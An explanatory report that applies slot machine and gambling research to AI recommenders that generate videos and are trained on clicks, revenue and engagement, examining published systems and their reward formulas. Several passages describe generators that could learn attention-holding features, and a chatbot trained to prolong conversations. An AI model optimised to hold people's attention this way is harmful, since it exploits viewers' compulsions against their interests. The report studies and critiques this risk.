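# AI feeds that generate content to hold attention, and what slot machine research predicts about them

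## Slot machines, generated feeds and the argument that links them

A recommender system is software that decides what each user sees next, such as a video, post or product. For most of their history, these systems could only choose among things people had already made. Some, called content-generating recommenders, now make the next item themselves to suit the user's predicted taste, and their developers train them on how users respond.

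Critics often compare feeds to slot machines, usually in passing. The comparison can be developed into an argument about product design, and gambling research is relevant to several steps of that argument. *Skill-Based Electronic Gaming Machines* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024) places electronic gambling machines among the products most strongly associated with gambling harm. Psychologists have run experiments on the machines for more than half a century, and regulators control how they work, including how they generate random numbers.

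### How a slot machine works

A slot machine, also called a poker machine or electronic gaming machine, takes a stake (the price of one play) and produces a random outcome. *How electronic gambling machines work*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS), a government research body, explains that the outcome is determined by a random number generator, a program whose output behaves like a stream of chance numbers. The spinning reels only display the result. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports that the generator in a modern machine runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand a second. When the player presses the button, the machine takes whichever value the cycle has reached. It looks that value up on a reel map, which lists the symbols on each virtual reel, and then checks the line of symbols against a pay table of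 prizes.

The reel map and the pay table together determine what the game costs. In *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?*, the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, gives the example of a simple machine with three reels of 20 positions each and a 50p stake. The reels have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations. Each winning symbol appears twice on every reel, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations produce each three-of-a-kind.

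| Winning line | Prize | Combinations out of 8,000 | Total paid if each came up once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bars | £250 | 8 | £2,000 |
| Three stars | £75 | 8 | £600 |
| Three bells | £45 | 8 | £360 |
| Three of any one fruit (four kinds) | £20 | 32 | £640 |
| All wins | | 56 | £3,600 |

At 50p each, 8,000 plays cost £4,000 and pay back £3,600 on average. The return to player is the amount paid back divided by the amount staked, which here is 90 per cent. The house edge is the remaining 10 per cent, or 5p per play. A designer can change these figures by making small changes to the reels. For example, adding a third cherry to the last reel raises the return to 92 per cent.

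An average like this describes very little of what a player experiences. Only 56 combinations in 8,000 win anything, or one play in 143, and more than half of the money returned comes from a jackpot that hits once in a thousand plays. Someone who plays a hundred times has about an even chance of winning nothing. According to the Commission, a fully random game needs on the order of a million plays or more to settle at its advertised return.

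A machine with an 85 per cent return keeps, on average, 15 per cent of every wager, including wagers made with earlier winnings. AIFS reports that many players take the figure to mean that they will go home with 85 per cent of their money. A person who inserts $10 and stakes $1 every five seconds would run out in a little over five minutes if the game performed exactly to its average. Real sessions vary widely. In a simulation by Australia's Productivity Commission, with $30 to spend and $1.50 staked every five seconds, the mean session lasted 13 minutes and 4 seconds and the median less than four minutes, because a few lucky runs pulled up the mean.

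It is less clear whether players notice the house edge. Harrigan and Dixon (2010), in *Government Sanctioned “Tight” and “Loose” Slot Machines*, simulated 2,000 newcomers who each brought $100 and played until it was gone, on either an 85 per cent or a 98 per cent payout version of the same game. The median player had much the same experience on both. However, AIFS cites a 2013 experiment in which people reportedly noticed when the edge varied between 2 and 15 per cent. Legal minimum payouts also differ. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires a theoretical payout of at least 75 per cent, most Australian states require 85 per cent in clubs and pubs, and Britain has no minimum.

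On a random machine, the odds in each game stay the same whatever happened in earlier ones, according to the Gambling Commission's *Return to player* (2020). A machine that has paid nothing all evening is no more likely to pay out on the next play. Players find this hard to believe. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) forbid a machine to display words such as "Due" or "Overdue" because they suggest that an outcome has become more likely than it is.

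Some British machines, including complex games found in pubs, are an exception. These "compensated" machines compare recent payouts with the target return and adjust the odds or prizes of later plays. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* prohibits this in online gambling, and Nevada forbids a gaming device to change any of its functions based on the share of stakes it has actually kept.

### Gambling disorder and problem gambling

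Gambling disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, requires at least four of nine criteria within twelve months, according to *Gambling disorder in a university hospital setting*. The criteria include returning to win back losses and repeatedly trying and failing to stop. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 emphasizes impaired control, gambling that crowds out other interests, and continuing despite harm. "Problem gambling" is a looser term. Clinicians often use it for people who have real difficulties with gambling but don't meet the threshold for diagnosis, while many surveys use it for the whole range of gambling problems, including the disorder.

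The World Health Organization (2024) estimates in *Gambling* that 1.2 per cent of the world's adults have a gambling disorder. An international public health commission estimates that the figure could be 15.8 per cent among adults who use online casino or slot products, as the University of Glasgow reported in *UofG experts join call for urgent global action on gambling harms*. The gap could arise because slot machines harm the people who play them, or because people already prone to gambling problems are drawn to slot machines.

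### Recommenders and engagement objectives

A conventional recommender is a scoring function. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as f(u, i), where the model uses the user's past behaviour, profile and current context to estimate how well user u and item i match. The system scores every candidate, sorts the list and shows the top few.

The model learns to score from records of past encounters, each labelled with how it went. The choice of label matters most because it defines a good match. An engagement objective uses a label that measures behaviour the system learns to increase, such as watch time, clicks, replies or return visits. For example, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) tests whether language models can guess what users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, will watch. It counts a "long view" when someone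 watches for more than about 18 seconds or to the end. A recommender trained on that label learns to rank videos likely to get long views at the top, but the label doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they spent the time.

AIFS, drawing on the anthropologist Natasha Schüll's fieldwork, gives slot machine designers' goals as revenue per available customer and "time on device".

### Two meanings of "generative recommender"

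Engineers use "generative recommender" for two quite different systems, and much of the technical literature covers the one less relevant to the comparison with gambling.

In that literature, the model generates an identifier for an existing item, such as a video someone else made. The identifier is a short string of codes that stands for the item's content. Large services used to run a cascade of scoring models, each passing a shorter list to the next. *RecoGEM* (2026) contrasts this with a single model that writes the identifier piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, and describes a system for running such a model at industrial scale. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) explains that engineers typically stop the model from inventing items by allowing it to generate only identifiers that belong to items in the catalogue.

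The second kind of system generates the video itself. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Kuaishou uses for advertising on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. It predicts the codes of a video that a given user would like, whether or not such a video exists, and other models then produce a video to match. Training optimises primarily for user feedback, with video quality and fit with the predicted interest as constraints. In live tests, the system raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87 per cent over a strong system that selects existing videos. The gain is modest, and it is in revenue rather than viewing time, but it shows that the system runs commercially at scale.

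Hou and colleagues use "generative recommendation" even more broadly, for any use of generative models in recommendation, including creating synthetic training data. A claim about generative recommenders may therefore have nothing to do with generated content.

The difference between recommending videos and generating them matters a great deal for the comparison with gambling. A recommender can at most find the most gripping video that anyone has uploaded. When a system generates the video, training can adjust its pace, its style and when it shows what the viewer is waiting for, as a slot machine designer adjusts the number of cherries on a reel. The same is true of a chatbot's replies if its developer trains them on whether people keep talking to it.

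### The argument from gambling

The case for expecting trouble from such systems, and for borrowing gambling law to deal with it, rests on four premises.

1. Features of slot machines, and not only traits of the people who play them, cause people to play longer and come to harm.
2. Content-generating recommenders have those features or will learn them.
3. The features work when no money is staked.
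4. Rules that limit the features reduce harm, and equivalent rules would do so for AI systems.

The first three together lead to a prediction about harm, and the last uses that prediction to support a policy. If any of them fails, generated feeds might still be harmful, but research on slot machines would no longer be the reason to think so.

The claim that product features cause harm is close to a standard view among gambling researchers. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* sums up a run of studies as showing that machines contribute more to gambling problems than other forms of gambling do, mainly because of structural characteristics (features of the product itself) such as fast play and quick payouts. The alternative explanation, raised earlier, is that vulnerable people choose the machines. Surveys that compare different kinds of gamblers cannot easily separate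 the two explanations, but experiments that change only one feature can. Pisklak and colleagues ran such experiments on near misses, which are losing lines that look close to a win. They compared near misses with losing lines that look nothing like a win, first in pigeons and then in people, and measured how long each kept responding after the wins had stopped.

Such an experiment can show that a feature prolongs play, but not that it causes harm, which builds up over months and outside the laboratory. Supporting the premise therefore also requires records of real gamblers, which are scarce. *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour*, which its authors call only the second study of its kind to use real-world data, found that the features of online casino games explained 7.7 per cent of the variation in how many games people played in a session. Adding measures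 of how the session had gone raised the figure to 26 per cent.

The 7.7 per cent figure does not refute the premise or establish that the player's character accounts for the rest. If nearly every game on a site is fast, speed could lengthen every session without explaining why some last longer than others, and the unexplained remainder includes chance. Better evidence against the premise would be a series of good experiments in which removing a feature left play unchanged, or long-term studies in which the choice of machine predicted nothing once researchers had allowed for what the players were like beforehand.

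The claim that recommenders have or will learn the features of slot machines needs two kinds of evidence. Inspecting a feed can show whether it already has a given feature, for example by measuring how many items a person gets through in a minute or how unpredictably the good ones arrive. A feed may not share these features, because a random slot machine's outcomes don't depend on what the player has done, whereas a recommender's next item does. It is harder to establish whether a system *will learn* such features. AIFS points out that slot machines have their features by design; in a recommender they could appear without anyone intending them. The way to test this is to compare the same generator's output before and after training on an engagement objective. If the later videos withheld their payoff more often, for example, that would support the premise. But training might mostly produce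 videos closer to people's interests, in which case the system would have learned relevance, which is not specific to slot machines.

Gambling involves a stake by definition, while most feeds charge nothing per item, so findings about slot machines may not apply to feeds. *Response to the Regulation of Video Games* describes how game developers use irregular, unpredictable rewards to keep people playing, and considers it "reasonable to assume" that free-to-play games may also be addictive. The direct way to test that assumption is to run the same game with and without a stake and see whether a given feature still prolongs play. Gambling laboratories have already produced some relevant data, because volunteers played for points in several of the experiments that Pisklak and colleagues review. Trials that switched off a feature of a feed for randomly chosen users would provide stronger evidence.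 Some slot machine features, however, make no sense without a stake. For example, a machine can present a loss as a win only if there is a payout to compare with the price of the play.

Evidence on regulation comes mostly from places that changed their rules. Italy and Finland both reduced their numbers of gambling machines, and Marionneau, Mandolesi and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*, tracked total consumption using gambling providers' financial figures. Such studies bear on the premise indirectly, because removing machines does not change how the remaining ones play, and spending is a rough proxy for harm. According to the World Health Organization, people who gamble at harmful levels generate around 60 per cent of losses, so the effect of a fall in spending depends heavily on whose spending fell. The clearest support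 would be a fall in harm after a rule changed one feature, such as the speed of play, with no similar fall in places without the rule. If gamblers simply moved to another product, the premise would be doubtful even for gambling.

Applying slot machine rules to AI systems requires deciding what the equivalent rules would be. A minimum time between plays easily becomes a minimum time between videos, but a maximum stake has no obvious counterpart in a free feed. A slot machine with a fixed pay table also cannot adapt to a rule, whereas a recommender that loses one feature keeps training towards the same engagement objective and may find another way to reach it. Testing whether this happens would require a trial long enough for the system to retrain.

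## How a system generates content for a viewer, and what it is rewarded for

Kuaishou's developers have published the formula that guides the training of their advertising system, Recommendation as Generation, and the process it uses to produce videos. Cheng and colleagues believe the system is the first to combine recommendation with personalised video generation at production scale.

### From viewing history to finished video

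The system first needs a common way to describe videos and tastes. A model that processes images and text converts each existing video into two lists of numbers, one for content, such as objects and topics, and one for style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. Training penalises overlap between the lists, which makes it easier to change a video's style while keeping its content.

The system then converts each list into a short string of codes, which engineers call a semantic identifier. It finds the closest match among 8,192 reference points, calculates the remaining difference, and finds the closest match to that difference in another set of 8,192. Early codes give a rough description and later ones refine it.

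Two codes allow about 67 million combinations. In *PROMISE*, a paper about a Kuaishou recommender that only selects videos, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that the possible codes often far outnumber the actual items. A recommender that selects has no video to show for an unused combination, but the generating system can use that combination as the specification for a new video.

When someone opens the app, a second model predicts the codes of a video that this person would respond to. Its inputs are the person's past behaviour and a profile that includes age, gender, region and type of device. It writes the codes one at a time, and each depends on the ones before it:

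p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ | user) = p(s₁ | user) × p(s₂ | s₁, user) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, user)

The prediction takes about a tenth of a second. The model trains continuously on new logs of what people saw and clicked, how long they watched and whether they then bought anything.

A language model then turns the predicted codes into a script that specifies the composition, camera movement, pacing and visual style of each shot. It learned this from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a woman aged 25 to 34 whose history suggests an interest in baby care, household essentials and good-value shopping. The system combines her interests with the product details to produce an advertisement in a style she is likely to respond to.

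Three production agents turn the script into a video. They are the same language model with different instructions and tools. The visual agent plans the scenes and their timing, and uses video generation models to make the footage. The audio agent adds speech and music that fit the cuts. The effects agent adds subtitles, transitions and a call to action, such as a prompt to buy. They can go back over the result at most twice, and the whole production takes about three minutes.

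### The reward formula

Viewers' responses return to the system through reinforcement learning, a method of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The system produces several candidates for the same input and scores each one. Training then favours the candidates that score above the group's average. In simplified notation, the score of a candidate video y is:

R(y) = F(y) − λₐ × max(0, τₐ − A(y)) − λ_q × max(0, τ_q − Q(y))

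F is user feedback, A is how well the video matches the predicted interest, and Q is the video's quality. Each τ is a threshold, and each λ is the weight of a penalty. A penalty is zero if the video meets the corresponding threshold and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

User feedback combines what people did, such as clicking, liking, saving or buying, with estimates of engagement from the models that Kuaishou already uses to rank content. Kuaishou adds the estimates because people's responses are sparse and arrive late.

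Suppose the system has made two candidate videos for one viewer. All numbers in this example are invented. The threshold is 0.70 for interest match and 0.60 for quality, and both penalties have a weight of 2.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Interest match | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Quality | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for interest match | 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Penalty for quality | 0 | 0 |
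| Reward | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Video A wins, although B is much better made and much closer to the viewer's interests. B gets no credit for exceeding the thresholds. Training on this pair would make videos like A more likely and videos like B less likely.

The penalties can still change the outcome, because Kuaishou's system adjusts their weights during training according to how far candidates fall short. Video B would win if the weight on interest match rose above 2.5. Kuaishou sets the thresholds for the production agents fairly high, at 1.1 standard deviations above the agents' average scores before reward training. If those scores followed a bell curve, about six in seven of the earlier videos would have missed each threshold. But the model that predicts a viewer's codes has a much lower threshold for interest match, and neither it nor the scriptwriting model has a quality penalty.

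No term in the formula measures whether the viewer was glad to have watched. A like or a save is some evidence of approval, but the formula adds it to clicks and purchases. A click that the viewer regrets a minute later counts as much as any other.

The tests of video quality don't fill this gap. Cheng and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the agents' videos with those from an older production process. These judges preferred the agents' videos in 52.9 per cent of comparisons and the older ones in 34.4 per cent, but they came from groups such as engineers, product managers and advertising clients. AI models also graded the videos, giving up to 25 points out of 100 for attractiveness. A video could earn some of those points with an opening hook, such as one that created suspense.

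Cheng and colleagues don't list viewing time among the responses in the reward, so their published formula doesn't directly reward the system for making people watch longer. Viewing time could still affect the reward indirectly, through the engagement estimates, and it is in the logs that train the model of each viewer's interests.

### What Kuaishou's live test measured

Making a video takes much longer than predicting what to show, so Kuaishou generates videos in the background and stores them by identifier. If a stored video matches both the content and style codes, the system shows it immediately. If only the content codes match, the system shows that video and schedules a version in the missing style. If no stored video matches the content codes, the system shows the nearest available one and queues the missing video for production.

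Anyone with the same predicted codes as the viewer whose taste prompted a video can therefore see it, though that viewer may never see it. Kuaishou is building a stock of videos that covers more and more predicted tastes, rather than making a unique video for each user.

About half of the full system's 1.87 per cent gain in advertising revenue didn't require generated videos. When the company tested a version that used the new identifiers but selected only existing videos, revenue rose by 0.902 per cent. Cheng and colleagues credit the rest of the gain to personalised generation, but the full system also added the reward training, and no test group received one without the other. Their paper gives no confidence interval for the revenue figures.

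A more serious limitation for the comparison with slot machines is that nobody measured how the videos changed. Cheng and colleagues experimented with the quality and interest components of the reward but always kept user feedback. They don't report whether training on feedback made the videos faster, more suspenseful or slower to reach the point.

### Learning from clicks on TikTok

ByteDance, which developed TikTok, has published a before-and-after comparison that comes closer. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes video advertisements for TikTok. A model chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as editing an advertiser's existing footage, mixing clips or generating new footage modelled on successful advertisements. It then writes detailed instructions for video generation and editing tools.

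The system tailors each video to a product rather than to a viewer. ByteDance makes 12 videos for the same product and shows them to users at random, bypassing the usual ranking because it would give some videos a better audience than others. It uses a video's click rate only after the video has been shown at least 1,000 times. It then pairs the best and worst performers in each group and trains a reward model on about a million such pairs to predict which video will attract more clicks.

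The reward model is only modestly accurate. It picks the better performer 60.85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Bu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model having no information about the individual user. Its accuracy improved when it had access to a video's sound, and they found that matching edits to the beat of the music was strongly associated with better performance. Sound and pacing are what gambling researchers call structural characteristics, although the association does not show that they caused the clicks.

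ByteDance also trained a separate model to rate quality by the standards of its advertising experts, partly to catch clickbait and visual defects. This model agreed with human judges on 69.5 per cent of pairs of videos, but it picked the video with more clicks only 53.3 per cent of the time, so expert opinion was a poor guide to what people would click on. Bu and colleagues suggest that most of the videos were already good enough, so other factors decided which ones succeeded.

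The two reward models made it possible to train the generator in different ways and compare the results. Each percentage in the table is how often a reward model rated the trained generator's video above one the generator made before any reward training.

| Training reward | Preferred for expected clicks | Preferred for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| Quality only | 50.78% | 60.24% |
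| Both (60% clicks, 40% quality) | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training on clicks alone left quality roughly unchanged, which is some evidence that training on engagement doesn't have to make videos worse. But the quality scores came from the same models that supplied the training rewards, and neither model was built to detect compulsive viewing. It could also matter that ByteDance's mixed reward is a weighted sum, which always rises with quality, whereas Kuaishou's reward stops rising with quality once a video reaches the threshold.

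In a live test on TikTok, training the generator on both rewards raised its click rate by 2.72 per cent, or about 27 extra clicks for every 1,000 it attracted before. The rate at which clicks led to a purchase or other result rose by 2.63 per cent, and the total value to advertisers rose by 9.61 per cent. So training a generator on people's responses can change their behaviour, at least a little, though it is unknown which features of the videos produced the change.

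### A proposal to generate for each viewer

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating each advertisement for a particular person at a particular moment. The system would also learn from the viewer's responses, so if they swipe away early, the next version gets to the point sooner. A series of advertisements could also tell a continuing story. In one example, a coffee machine first appears as the answer to a rushed weekday morning, then as part of a pleasant routine at home, and later at a weekend brunch, before a stronger push to buy.

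They also suggest that, to get around the long production time, the system could play an opening made in advance and generate the rest while the person watches, using their reactions to decide what comes next. Neither Kuaishou's nor ByteDance's system changes a video in response to the viewer while it is playing.

The evidence for NextAds comes from small experiments without live users. Xu and colleagues took the histories of 50 people, matched each person with five products, and used an AI model to score the resulting advertisements out of 10. Personalisation raised the score for matching a viewer's preferred presentation from 1.77 to 7.12, and for matching their preferred content from 1.52 to 5.09. In a second experiment, they placed advertisements inside videos that people had watched. The advertisements fitted in much better when the system had information about the viewer and the surrounding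 video, but they became much more alike, with the diversity score falling from 9.64 to 2.80.

That loss of variety is a reason to doubt that personalisation can hold attention indefinitely. Xu and colleagues warn that excessive personalisation could tire viewers, and suggest adding unfamiliar styles and unexpected openings. They also warn that a system which learns what persuades each person could unduly influence that person's decisions, but their experiments tested neither risk.

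### Where companies measure viewing time

The published gains in viewing time come from recommenders that select existing videos. Guo and colleagues tested one on Kuaishou for seven days, with about 20 million users in each of the test and control groups. Like the generating system, their recommender predicts semantic identifiers, but after each code it drops choices that are heading towards irrelevant videos. Total video watch time rose by 0.431 per cent, and total time in the app rose by 0.121 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.20 per cent).

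For someone who watches an hour of video a day, the first figure is about 15 extra seconds. The smaller rise in total app time suggests that some of the extra viewing replaced other things people did in the app. A gain in watch time can therefore overstate how much more time people spend on a product.

Another Kuaishou recommender takes into account when someone reacts during a video, on the theory that a like after two seconds expresses interest in something different from a like near the end. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation*, report that the system raised watch time by 0.34 per cent, a measure of user retention by 0.162 per cent, and interactions such as likes and comments by 8.1 per cent. Kuaishou now uses it for all its traffic.

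These percentages are smaller than the 1.87 per cent gain in revenue, but the two aren't directly comparable, because advertising revenue can rise when people buy more during the same amount of viewing. Kuaishou had also improved its recommenders many times before it made these gains in watch time, and a large service can accumulate such gains with each new release.

### Vibes, Sora and Meta's plans

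Consumer apps have also offered feeds of generated video. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced one called Vibes in 2025. The news site techyes compared it to OpenAI's Sora app and reported that people had generated more than 20 billion images in Vibes by the time Meta announced its results that October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Vibes an example of "a new content type enabled by AI".

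The 20 billion figure measures how much people made, not how long anyone watched. Apps like these also work differently from Kuaishou's system. A person asks for a video, and the feed may then show it to others. The material is generated, but for most viewers the app still chooses among things that other people decided to make.

By July 2026, Zuckerberg was describing something closer to generating content for each individual. During Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said that people's feeds already included posts from friends, accounts they follow, and creators they don't follow. In the future, he said, the company's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content", which he expected to make its services more useful and engaging. Neither he nor Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, mentioned Vibes in their prepared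 remarks.

Li reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10 per cent in a year, which she attributed largely to better recommendations, and that time spent on Facebook video had grown by 9 per cent. Both figures compare one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed. A single improvement has a much smaller effect. Meta's largest ever upgrade to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent.

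Li also told investors that Meta's revenue depends on offering engaging experiences and on making money from that engagement. This gives Meta a reason to train a future generator on time spent, but it isn't evidence that the company has done so.

Meta already uses generation and feedback together in advertising. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI ad-making tools, and a new tool helps advertisers use performance data to decide what to make next. Meta also introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which, despite its name, chooses which ad to show.

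### How close these systems come to maximising one person's time

The concern about generated feeds is that a system could make new material, tailor it to one person, and learn from how long that person stays. Each published system has only some of these properties.

| System described by | Makes new videos | Fits the video to | Outcome in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | People with the same predicted codes | Advertising revenue |
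| Bu and colleagues | Yes | A product | Clicks, purchases, advertiser value |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | One viewer | No live test |
| Guo and colleagues | No | One viewer, by selection | Watch time, app time |
| Li and colleagues | No | One viewer, by selection | Watch time, interactions, retention |

Of the systems in use, Kuaishou's generator comes closest to a feed that generates content to hold attention. Making it respond to each viewer in real time would require much faster production, which Cheng and colleagues name as a goal for future work. Changing what it maximises would be easier, because Kuaishou already records watch time and could add it to the feedback term without changing the rest of the formula. The system can also work without product information, because its developers designed the scriptwriting model to handle ordinary videos as well as advertisements.

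The comparison with gambling may not require a unique video for each viewer. Everyone who plays a particular slot machine gets the same reels and pay table, and the machine can still hold their attention. A generator could learn a pace or a pattern of suspense that works on most people and use it in videos that thousands of them watch. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would meet the stricter description more easily, since it already writes each reply for one person and can do so within seconds.

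## Unpredictable rewards: what reinforcement schedules explain

A common explanation for the pull of slot machines and feeds is that both reward people unpredictably. Psychologists study such rewards through reinforcement schedules, the rules for when a response earns a reward. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner set out the main types in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957).

### Ratio and interval schedules

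On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of responses. A fixed-ratio schedule might reward every tenth press of a lever. A variable-ratio schedule might require an average of ten presses per reward, but the number changes from one reward to the next.

On an interval schedule, the first response after an interval of time earns the reward, and earlier responses earn nothing. The interval can be fixed, like the wait for a daily mail delivery, or variable, like the wait for a friend's message.

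Haw explains in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement* that a slot machine runs a random-ratio schedule, on which every response has the same chance of reward. Textbooks often describe it as a variable-ratio schedule instead. He gives the example of a variable-ratio schedule that requires one, two, three or four responses, equally often and in shuffled order. The chance of reward is 1 in 4 on the first response, 1 in 3 on the second and 1 in 2 on the third, and reward is certain on the fourth. Raising the bet after each loss would be sensible on this schedule, but it wouldn't help on a random-ratio schedule with the same average, where the chance stays at 40 per cent.

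Wins on a random-ratio schedule also tend to come close together, with occasional long gaps. Haw placed 856 bets on a real machine that paid out once every 2.56 plays on average. More than 35 per cent of wins came on the play right after another win, compared with 25 per cent in the variable-ratio example.

It is unclear whether people play differently on the two schedules. Haw knew of only one published comparison in humans, from 1980. It found no difference, but it had only 20 students gambling pretend money and could have detected only a very large effect.

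A feed combines different reinforcement schedules. Swiping resembles a ratio schedule because each swipe brings a new item, but it isn't a random-ratio schedule because the chance that the next item will be good depends on what the viewer has done. Checking for messages or likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, since refreshing more often doesn't make friends reply sooner. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes such irregular rewards as a reason people keep checking, and reports that a co-founder of the dating app Tinder acknowledged taking inspiration from behaviourist research.

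This difference could affect how habits form. Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) note in *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* that random-ratio and random-interval schedules influence whether an animal acts for the reward or out of habit.

### Why behaviour continues after the rewards end

If each play has a 1 in 10 chance of reward, the probability of 30 unrewarded plays in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the chance were 1 in 2, that probability would be about one in a billion.

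If each play has a chance p of reward, the probability of n unrewarded plays in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how long a run must be before its probability falls below 5 per cent.

| Chance of reward on each play | Unrewarded plays needed |
|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 3 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 143, as on the Gambling Commission's example machine | 427 |

A player who bet every five seconds on the last machine would have to lose every bet for more than half an hour to reach that point. Few players would do this calculation, but it shows why it is hard to notice that rewards have stopped when they were rare to begin with.

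When a behaviour is no longer rewarded, it gradually disappears, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction is usually slower after partial reward than after constant reward, a pattern called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two classic explanations, neither of which requires the animal to estimate probabilities. According to frustration theory, the animal has learned to keep responding even when it expects disappointment. According to sequential theory, it has learned that a string of failures often comes before a reward.

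In *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) tested the effect with 122 people on a simulated slot machine. On each turn, participants could gamble 3p or skip. Gambles won 30 per cent of the time for some participants and 70 per cent for others, with an average prize of 20p. Once a participant had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning for the last 50 turns. The researchers also varied the pause between turns.

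| Win rate before payouts stopped | Pause between turns | Gambles in the last 50 turns, as implied by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 seconds | 26 |
| 30% | 3 seconds | 19 |
| 70% | 3 seconds | 8 |
| 70% | 10 seconds | 6 |

People who had won less often kept gambling much longer after the wins stopped. But while the machine was still paying, people who won more often gambled more often. So a schedule that makes people slow to quit is not necessarily the one that makes them play most.

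The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone had to win £10 before the payouts stopped, so people with the lower win rate needed more than three times as many plays. That extra practice could explain some of their persistence. The machine was also profitable to play even at the lower win rate, unlike a real slot machine.

Extinction tests in humans have further problems. Pisklak and colleagues point out that many people stop responding almost immediately while a few continue for a long time, so an average can be misleading. Stopping all rewards may also make people feel they are doing a different task. Real slot machines never stop paying altogether, so these experiments are most relevant to why players keep going through long losing runs.

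*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* cites a 2012 study in which frequent gamblers took longer to stop responding after rewards ended. James and colleagues suggest that long exposure to gambling could cause this, but people who are slow to give up might also be more likely to become regular gamblers.

### Dopamine and uncertain rewards

Dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate, helps the brain learn about rewards. Much of the theory concerns the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a reward worth 1 arrives half the time, the expected value is 0.5. Each reward then produces an error of +0.5, and each omission an error of −0.5. If the reward always arrives, the expected value is 1 and the error is zero.

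In *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*, Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) use this idea to compare gambling with drugs. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, even when the user knows what is coming. Gambling has no such chemical effect, but its wins are random, so each one remains a surprise. They propose that this continued surprise lets gambling cues keep gaining motivational pull, much as drug cues do.

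Their main evidence is an experiment on monkeys by Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003). Each picture signalled a different chance of juice, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25. When juice was certain, dopamine neurons responded to the picture but not to the juice. When it was uncertain, activity also rose gradually between the picture and the moment the juice was due. The rise was steepest at 50 per cent, where uncertainty was greatest, and activity was higher still when the amount of juice varied most. Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that a similar rise while the reels spin could reinforce gambling.

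Later research suggests that the rise may depend partly on the reward getting closer in time, not on uncertainty alone. The monkeys' behaviour is another reason for caution. They licked the spout more in anticipation as juice became more likely, and licked most when it was certain, not when it was most uncertain.

Slot machines' win rates are also far from the 50 per cent at which the signal was strongest. One measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no reward is its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 when that chance is 50 per cent. James and colleagues give a win rate of 9 per cent for a mechanical three-reel machine, which makes the variance about 0.08. This figure doesn't include the added uncertainty from prizes that vary in size.

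Studies of rats give some evidence of lasting changes. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, rats that had experienced uncertain rewards for 15 days reacted more strongly to amphetamine. The researchers called this provisional support for the theory and left open whether such schedules are a valid model of gambling.

Clark and Zack have since proposed that variable rewards and frequent exposure are preconditions of behavioural addiction, including to gaming, shopping and social media. They argue that endless scrolling and personalised recommendations add new sources of variability. Their proposal helps explain why a weekly lottery draw is less habit-forming than a slot machine, although both are random. The Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, which Clark directs, adds that uncertainty has little motivating effect unless it is resolved. Slot machines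 and short videos both resolve it within seconds.

Zack and colleagues acknowledge that most uncertain activities are not addictive. They argue that a person's needs also matter. For example, a gambler with large debts has more reason to pursue a large win. If so, we can't conclude that a feed is addictive just because it is unpredictable.

### How well schedules explain slot machine play

In *Modeling Gambling*, Bizo and Armour (2014) had adults play a simulated machine on a series of random-ratio schedules. A mathematical model developed from animal research described their behaviour well. As wins became rarer, the rate of play first rose and then fell.

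Other findings are harder to explain by how often a machine pays. Haw (2008), in *The relationship between reinforcement and gaming machine choice*, looked at 33 people who switched machines during an experiment. Their choices were related to how much money each machine had paid back, but not to how often it had paid. The finding is only suggestive because the sample was small and Haw ran this analysis after seeing the main results.

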